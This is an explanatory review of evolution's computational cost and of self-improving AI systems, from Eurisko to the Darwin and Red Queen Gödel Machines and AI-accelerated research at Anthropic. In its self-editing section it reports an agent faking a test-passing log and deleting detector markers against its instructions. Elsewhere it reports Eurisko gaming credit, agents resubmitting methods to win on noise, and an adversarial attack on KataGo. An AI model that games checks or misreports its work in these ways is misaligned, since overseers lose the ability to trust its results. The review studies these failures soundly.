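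The timing of evolution offers another clue. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed, the share that do so as early as the Earth did is therefore:

(time taken / time available)^n

The Earth took about 4.4 billion years to produce intelligence, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about another 1.1 billion, so intelligence appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the habitable period. Of the planets that produce intelligence, 21 per cent would do so this early if there were seven hard steps, but only about 1 per cent would if there were 20. The number of hard steps is therefore probably small, unless some other event would have ended the Earth's habitable period much sooner.

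Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. But timing doesn't show how hard each step was, because in a history where intelligence did evolve, a step that normally takes a trillion years would have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten billion. Evolution may therefore still have needed a few enormous strokes of luck, perhaps before the first nervous systems.

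### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if one replay of evolution would be enough, it would take a lot of computation. Engineers would not have to evolve metabolism or immune systems, so Shulman and Bostrom count only nerve cells. They estimate that the world's insects have about 10^24 at any one time, and raise the total to 10^25 to allow for other animals. They calculate that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how detailed its simulation of each cell is. The lower figure seems too low, because even their simplest models, at about one operation per cell per second, would require 10^34.

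*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the total number of operations performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying these figures gives 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's method gives a similar figure, about 3 × 10^41, with the simplest cell models.

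The largest known training run was for Grok 4, released in 2025, and took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, which would put the largest runs of 2026 at around 2.5 × 10^27. Cotra's figure of 10^41 is 40 trillion times larger. Another 20 years of growth at that rate would close the gap, but electricity would run short long before then. At 10^12 operations per joule, roughly what recent AI chips achieve, 10^41 operations would use nearly a billion years of the world's current electricity generation.

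A designer could probably avoid much of this computation. In nature, mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring, and much of natural selection consists of contests between parasites and immune systems. Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than necessary and that luck often obscured which animals were better. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. About 14 would bring Cotra's figure within reach of today's largest runs. But a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, and neither estimate includes that computation. Simple artificial worlds might be enough, but nobody knows how simple they can be.

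AI systems have acquired some abilities with far less computation than animals did. AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II at a professional level, took about 10^23 operations to train. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals performed that many in a hundredth of a second. However, AlphaStar first learned from human games, and current language models learn from human writing. Because these systems learned from what evolved brains had produced, their training is not evidence that a computer could evolve intelligence from scratch with little computation.

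Yampolskiy argued in 2018 that nobody had evolved substantial software from scratch without human help, and that the main reason was the amount of computation required. Ordinary code is also hard to evolve because changing one character at random usually stops a program from running, which leaves few useful intermediate versions.

### Models of evolving programs

Chaitin, who proved limits on what formal systems can establish about complexity, looked for a mathematical model in which evolution provably works. In his model, an organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and larger numbers are fitter. A mutation is also a program, which turns the organism's code into new code. Mutations occur at random, and shorter ones are more likely. If the new organism outputs a larger number, it replaces the old one.

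The goal is to find the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output. Trying programs at random takes about 2^N attempts, while cumulative selection takes between N² and N³. If N is 100, ignoring constant factors, random search takes about 10^30 attempts and cumulative selection takes between ten thousand and a million.

But a mutated program may run for ever without producing a number, and no computer can tell in every case whether it will. Chaitin had to assume an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell. He therefore proved how powerful cumulative selection can be with a perfect evaluator, but his model is not a case of a weak evaluator selecting something stronger than itself.

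Changing programs instead of their outputs can make structured results much more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* gives the example of a monkey typing at random. Its chance of typing the first 15,000 digits of π is at most one in 10^15,000. But a 133-character program can print those digits, and the chance of typing that program on a keyboard with 100 keys is one in 10^266, which is still tiny but vastly higher.

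Hector Zenil and his colleagues tested a version of this idea that computers can run. They represented networks of interacting genes as grids of 0s and 1s and evolved them towards chosen targets. They favoured mutations that made the grid simpler, using an approximation of algorithmic complexity because nobody can calculate it exactly. The networks reached their targets significantly faster than with ordinary random mutations. Parts of the grid that had become simple also tended to stay unchanged, and Zenil compared these to genes.

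The no-free-lunch theorems suggest that favouring simple grids helps only when the target has a simple structure. Quanta Magazine reports that most experts doubt biological evolution works this way, because they know of no natural mechanism that could estimate algorithmic complexity. Lee Spector, who evolves programs, was also sceptical that the result would apply to other problems. He warned that rewarding short programs can delete code that later generations would have used. His group had more success shortening programs after they had evolved, sometimes to a quarter of their original size, which made them work better on new data.

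### What the designer still supplies

In these experiments, people chose what could vary and what counted as success. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) explains that the designer of any evolutionary algorithm has to choose an encoding (the way a candidate's "genes" describe it), a rule for reproduction and mutation, and a test of fitness. The candidates also need an environment to act in.

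How a system is encoded can determine whether evolution makes progress. A list of every connection in a human brain would have at least 10^14 entries, and random changes would alter them one at a time. The human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information. It directs how the brain grows rather than listing the connections, so one mutation can change many connections in a coordinated way. Hannun thinks machine evolution will need similarly indirect encodings to produce anything as complex as the brain.

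The mutation rule can change a program's characters at random or, in recent systems, use a language model to propose sensible edits. The fitness test is harder to get right, because evolved programs regularly exploit mistakes in it, as Ofria's did. Animals can't do this, since their survival doesn't depend on a programmer's definition of it.

Designers can leave more of these choices to evolution. Hannun describes algorithms that start with organisms that can reproduce but let the encoding, the reproduction rule and the fitness test evolve. At the extreme, a designer specifies only the basic laws of an artificial world and waits for self-copying structures to appear. Leaving a choice open removes an assumption that might have been wrong, but it takes more computation because evolution has to discover what the designer could have supplied. Hannun suggests starting at roughly the equivalent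 of the first large multicellular organisms. By then, organisms had genes, could reproduce and had made the slow transition from single cells to large bodies, but they were still simple enough to imitate.

In an artificial world without a fixed fitness test, someone also has to notice if intelligence appears, which natural evolution never required. Hannun points out that this intelligence might not resemble that of humans or animals, and that in a very large simulation it can be hard to tell whether anything has even started to evolve. A designer who leaves out the fitness test therefore still needs an evaluator to search the results.

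## How far have self-improving programs got?

Researchers have tried to write self-improving programs since the 1950s, but had little success for about half a century. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many people in the field had come to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". The learning programs they had built improved for a while and then stopped improving. Newer programs have got much further, though each still relies on something that people chose in advance.

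### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall's main examples are AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, made small changes to their definitions, and pursued the results that its rules scored as interesting. It rediscovered prime numbers, but its later concepts were mostly worthless. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1983 that AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language whose basic operations resemble those of elementary mathematics. Small changes to a short definition therefore often produced another meaningful concept, but as the definitions got longer, most changes produced nonsense.

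Lenat designed Eurisko to overcome this by letting it also change the rules that guided its search, but it stalled too. One of its rules earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of rules that had contributed to valuable discoveries.

Hall accepts that these programs hit a ceiling but doubts that every program must. He argues that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life by the same reasoning. He also considers the objection that a program must be biased towards some kinds of answer to learn quickly, which can prevent it from finding others. Individual scientists get stuck in this way, but science as a whole continues because different people have different biases. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, though it may take a community of AI systems as capable as research scientists.

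### Learning from the rules of a game

AlphaZero improved from random play to beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It trained for nine hours on 44 million games against itself. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it then won 155 and lost six.

AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position and predicts who will win. Before each move in training, the program uses the network to explore about 800 continuations, then favours the moves that led to good positions. If the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent but the search finds that it usually wins, the program might play it 60 per cent of the time. Training moves the network's probability towards 60 per cent, so the next search starts from a better guess. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the network's predictions to fit the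 result.

Without those results, the network would only learn to match its own searches. The rules always identify the winner correctly, even though they don't explain how to play well. The games don't become too easy, because the opponent improves at the same rate.

But self-play tests a program only in the positions its own style of play produces. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mostly by self-play. Their best attack won more than 97 per cent of its games by building a ring of stones that KataGo misjudged. The attacking program was otherwise a poor player, and such positions had rarely come up in KataGo's training.

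### Programs that set their own problems

Unlike chess, most reasoning tasks don't come with an endless supply of problems and reliable answers. In 2025 Absolute Zero addressed this by having a language model write its own problems as short computer programs. For example, the model might write a program and an input, then try to predict the output. The system then runs the program to get the right answer. This training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent.

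Researchers call such methods "zero-data" because they need no human-written problems. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so unlike AlphaZero, it did not start from nothing.

A program that sets its own problems also has to make them hard enough. Mahoney thought that choosing hard problems would take as much intelligence as solving them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a simple alternative for optimisation problems, which is to measure their difficulty. One model proposes the problems and tries to solve each one several times. The system keeps a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail.

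The solver can learn from those problems because its training compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the solver learns nothing. As the solver improves, problems that were once impossible start to meet the condition. The system begins with an empty collection of problems, removes duplicates, and trains the solver on 80 per cent new problems and 20 per cent old ones.

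So the proposer doesn't have to know in advance which problems are hard, but it may settle on a few types that reliably earn a reward. Chen and colleagues list this loss of variety as a common reason such systems stall.

### Why a model can learn from its own judgements

A model can also improve without a computer or a game to mark its answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a method in which a model produces many answers, judges them itself, and then trains on the ones it rated highly. This can work because a model may recognise a right answer that it does not usually produce. The generation–verification gap is how much better a system is at recognising good answers than at producing them.

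The precision ceiling also applies when a model evaluates its own answers. Its judgement can be poor and still help, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts all of those and 20 of the wrong ones. About 71 per cent of the 70 answers it keeps are right. If training makes its new answers resemble those 70, its accuracy rises from 50 to about 71 per cent. But the remaining mistakes are all of a kind that it accepts, so a second round achieves nothing unless its judgement has also improved. This kind of self-improvement tends to run out because the gain comes from information that was already in the model.

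Song and colleagues found that one measure of the gap grows with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Larger models may therefore have more room to improve by judging their own output.

The gap also depends on the subject. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could recall it, but with enough training the gap usually closed. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, recall declined faster than recognition and the gap reopened.

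Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading models. When asked for the score of a professional basketball game from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time. But when given a score to check, it accepted the correct one 80 per cent of the time and rejected an altered one 88 per cent of the time. If it rejected its own mistakes as reliably as altered scores, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy to about 87 per cent, though its own mistakes are probably harder for it to spot.

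Models could usually both recall and recognise share prices, which many sources report, so self-judging had little to improve. They could do neither with old lottery numbers, which few sources repeat. Self-judging therefore helps most with facts that a model has partly learned, and it cannot supply facts missing from its training.

It can also preserve outdated facts. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as true. Such a model cannot use its own judgement to choose between the two.

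### What happens without an outside check

A model trained on its own output without any selection tends to lose whatever is rare. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the phrases in a model's output, and its successor learns from a sample of 1,000 phrases. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample doesn't contain the phrase, in which case the successor never learns it. If each successor exactly copies the frequencies in its sample, the phrase has about an 84 per cent chance of disappearing within ten generations.

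Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10 per cent of the original human text in each round prevented most of the damage. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems can use outside information. Nobody knows how little of it a system needs to avoid degrading.

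Some systems select answers by majority vote, rewarding the model for giving its own most common answer. This can help if that answer is usually right. Training the small model in Iyengar's experiment to always give its most common answer would raise its accuracy from 27 to about 43 per cent, but no further. On the other problems, it would always give the same wrong answer.

The votes can also become less reliable as the problems get harder. R-Zero, a zero-data system from 2025, used majority votes to mark problems it had set itself. Over three rounds, the share of correct marks fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

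*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better rewards or better control over the training problems would prevent such failures. A strict filter on which problems entered training kept every version stable, even when the reward was only agreement with the model's own answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards tested kept training stable.

They also found that giving the proposer access to the true answers hastened collapse if the solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself, because clean problems helped the solver settle faster on consistent but wrong answers. One reliable component therefore does not guarantee a reliable system, and even a stable model may not improve on where it started.

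Repeated self-criticism tends to stall. Chen and colleagues describe *The Mirror Loop*, a study in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the rounds as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check at the third round restarted progress.

### Programs that edit their own code

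Hall expected the first human-level AI systems to do the work of secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was undeveloped in 2007. Language models turned out to be good at programming, which allowed researchers to return to the idea behind Eurisko, a program that rewrites itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's demand for proof with trials. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. The agent can edit the program but not the model. Each round has four steps:

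1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model studies the agent's test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents. This helps because cumulative selection can get stuck when every nearby change makes things worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

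The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

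The improvements also helped with a different model and a different test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, scored 59.5 per cent in the SWE-bench agent, compared with 19 per cent in the original agent. The same design also doubled the original score on Polyglot, a test that had not been used to select it. Both the self-editing and the archive mattered. In separate comparisons, progress soon slowed when the first agent made all the edits, and one bad edit made later improvements harder when the system kept only the latest agent.

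The system also faked successes. Sakana AI, a company involved in the research, reported that an agent had written a false log that made it look as if it had run and passed tests. The researchers then tried using the system to reduce such fabrications, with a detector that looked for special markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers could trace what had happened because the archive recorded every change to the code.

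The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed on the assumption that agents with higher scores will have better descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how good an agent's descendants will be from the combined results of the agent and the descendants it already has. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its three descendants solve 30 each, while agent B solves 40 and its three descendants solve 55 each. A has the higher score, but A and its descendants succeed 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent for B and its descendants, so the search favours B.

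This method found better agents with less computing time. Wang and colleagues developed one agent using GPT-5 mini, then ran it with the stronger GPT-5 on another version of SWE-bench, where it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents.

In both systems, better coding is supposed to lead to better self-editing, which is plausible only because self-editing is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed, handwritten procedure for turning test results into instructions. It lets agents rewrite that procedure and applies the method to tasks other than coding. This is closer to recursive self-improvement because the system can change how it improves.

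Agents are not yet good at every kind of self-editing. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which agents could consult reusable written instructions as they worked. Instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

### When the evaluator evolves too

A fixed test stops being useful once every candidate does well on it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators improve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

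If evaluators could change freely, they might start giving higher scores for the same work. To prevent this, the system divides the search into periods and uses a single, fixed evaluator to score all the agents in each one. During the period, the search also produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. At the end, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores, because keeping them would mix two standards.

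The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. An evaluator that is right on nine of ten examples gets an estimate of about 64 per cent, while one that is right on 85 of 100 gets about 78 per cent. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to win because of luck on a few examples.

The anchor, or ground truth, comes from people or from running code. It is past decisions to accept or reject papers for evaluators of scientific papers, human grades for evaluators of mathematical proofs, and software changes known to be good or bad for code reviewers. In a blog post, Iacob and colleagues explain that this ground truth must remain part of the test to stop the system from diverging.

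On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 23 of the 28 tasks reserved for the final test (82.1 per cent), compared with 21 (75.0 per cent) for a similar search with fixed evaluators. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7 and 69.9 per cent of 166 tasks, a difference of three tasks. The new method used fewer tokens on Polyglot, but these results are only weak evidence that it finds better programming agents.

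The difference was larger for writing scientific papers. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of papers from the fixed-evaluator system and 40.5 per cent from the new one. The new system used about five times as much computation to find the program that wrote those papers, but another program it found with roughly the same computation as the fixed-evaluator system reached 38.8 per cent. All four reviewers accepted more of the new system's papers, including the three reviewers that had not evolved in the same search as the writing program.

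No human expert judged the papers, so they may have become better or only more persuasive to AI reviewers. Two results gave good reason to worry about persuasion. In a control experiment with a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted. Another reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

To correct this bias, the system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of AI-written papers and about 30 per cent of human papers. However, its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, down from the previous reviewer's 84 per cent. Nobody checked whether the AI-written and human papers were equally good, so equal acceptance rates may not be fair.

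Results for proofs were mixed. The best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by humans for olympiad problems. Without the marks from the evaluator that had evolved alongside it, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The human-designed system also earned full marks more often.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor would let evaluators drift, and that a good one limits them to the distinctions it already contains. Rewarding reviewers for catching earlier mistakes is one way to get past that limit, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake.

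### Improving the machinery of AI

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves algorithms instead of its own code. People provide a starting program and another program that scores it. Language models propose changes, and the system keeps promising versions as starting points for further changes. Among other things, it has found better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres and simpler circuits for Google's AI chips.

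AlphaEvolve also found a faster method for part of the calculation used to train Gemini, the family of language models it uses. This reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AI output therefore improved the process that produces AI, though a saving this small would not by itself lead to rapid growth. The test was also unusually clear, because a computer can check that a new method gives the right result and measure how long it takes.

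AlphaEvolve and the other systems improve different things, but people fixed important parts of each one:

| System | What changes | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The network's judgement of moves and positions | The rules, search method and learning method |
| Absolute Zero | The model and its practice problems | The programming language, types of problem and learning method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's instructions and tools | The language model, tests and rules for choosing parents |
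| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's instructions and tools | The language model, tests and method for estimating a family's promise |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, their evaluators and the code that edits both | The language model, anchor and rules for replacing evaluators |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms for a chosen task | The language models, scoring program and search method |

### Does progress depend on the evaluator?

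In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues rank tests that run code just below proof checkers, followed by AI judges and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. They call the link between stronger evaluators and stronger self-improvement "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law".

Part of the pattern may come from what researchers can measure. Progress is easier to demonstrate in chess or programming than in creative writing, even if a system improves equally in all three. Reliable tests also often take few resources to run, so systems that use them can make more attempts. *The Mirror Loop* is better evidence that the evaluator itself matters, because progress resumed when the researchers added a check to a stalled process.

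A system with a reliable evaluator can still fail because of the way it learns from the results. The survey describes models that learned to write code from the results of real tests. Their success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the test results were still accurate.

A-Evolve-Training, another system in the survey, recovered from a misleading score. It spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter language model, and it chose the data, ran the training and selected which changes to keep without human help. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry. Partway through, its internal score reached record highs while its results on the outside target stayed the same. The system began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign, which it could do only because it had an outside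 result for comparison.

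## How much does AI research still depend on human judgement?

AI companies also improve their models by proposing changes and selecting which to keep. Someone sets an aim, picks a problem, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, interprets the results and decides whether to use them in the next model. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and they have begun to choose experiments too. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

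The steps that people still do can limit the whole process. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding can at most double the number of projects they finish, unless they switch to projects that need more code. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one participant reported testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

### The pace at Anthropic

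METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low,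 or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase in pace. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises METR's conclusion that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

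Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by observing a large enough acceleration or by expecting one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on its observations of current models.

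Some people at the leading companies expect AI to take over the remaining steps soon. Lermen (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. For that to happen, AI systems would have to be good at deciding what is worth trying, a skill researchers often call research taste.

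### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model being tested described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next. It had up to 40 hours of computing time on one AI chip for each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data or training a model to predict human preferences.

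Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent and without AI advice. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. Models' speed at reaching good results has therefore improved much faster than their ability to improve on those results.

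The tasks did not require the model to make some of the hardest judgements. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, deliberately picking ones with results that were easy to verify and quick to obtain. Every submission received a score that the model could use to plan its next experiment.

### Fixing failures that a test can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a similar problem in safety research. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. Each agent read about earlier attempts, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. The evaluator disqualified methods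 that damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen. On deception, the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing a result. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is.

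A second comparison is better evidence of the value of human judgement. In it, 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. A good first guess saves little time when testing an idea takes half an hour. Wen and colleagues' agents, which worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, also relied on repeated scoring.

In a smaller experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. A weaker AI system did improve a stronger one here, but the agent had been working to raise the same score used in the comparison, and that score covered only the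 ten chosen failures.

The researchers detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score through random variation. None of the winning methods came from an attempt that involved cheating. The larger limitation is that agents cannot use this approach on a failure that nobody has a test for.

### Judging a proposal before anyone tries it

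Researchers usually have to decide which projects to pursue before they have any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make this kind of choice in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model must identify the proposal that researcher preferred.

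Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the labels. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 tests out of 20. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing as well as Fable 5 would have been roughly 40 per cent. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

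Part of the problem may be easy to correct. Many of the proposals were answers to a research question, and the models often focused on how well each proposal answered it, even though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 matched 69 per cent of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have matched only about a quarter on the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

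The labels are uncertain, because they record opinions about proposals that nobody had carried out. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. Sometimes one of them had misread the proposal, but more often they disagreed about what would work or what mattered most.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

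agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77 per cent implies that q is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would then match only 87 per cent of the labels, and a model that matched 60 per cent would be right about 64 per cent of the time. Random errors in the labels would therefore explain little of the gap between Fable 5 and the experts. But agreement of 53 per cent implies that q is only about 0.62, so experts may also be poor at judging typical proposals. The calculation also fails if researchers share prejudices, because a model that disagreed with them might be right.

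In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, then compared more than 90,000 of the agents' proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered only 18 per cent as much of the papers' content as the papers covered of one another's. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their concrete methods and research plans.

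A proposal can be good even if nobody has pursued it, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals compared least favourably with the papers on expected chance of success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst of all. The models tested included cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

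There is also some evidence of better AI judgement on smaller decisions. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, describes a test in which Anthropic compared the next step an AI system proposed during real research sessions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.7's suggestion was better in 50 per cent of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60 per cent. However, the researcher had already chosen the project, and the session record gave the model much more information than a short proposal would.

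### Running a whole project

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on every research step after choosing the question. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data differ from what it was designed for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers, a method Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation.

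The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments without help, although people fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

However, the authors gave both papers clear rejections, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours and then argued that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

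Each agent could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper. This reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at recognising good research than at producing it. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts, so the rejections do not show whether this reviewer would recognise a good paper.

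Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, but two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

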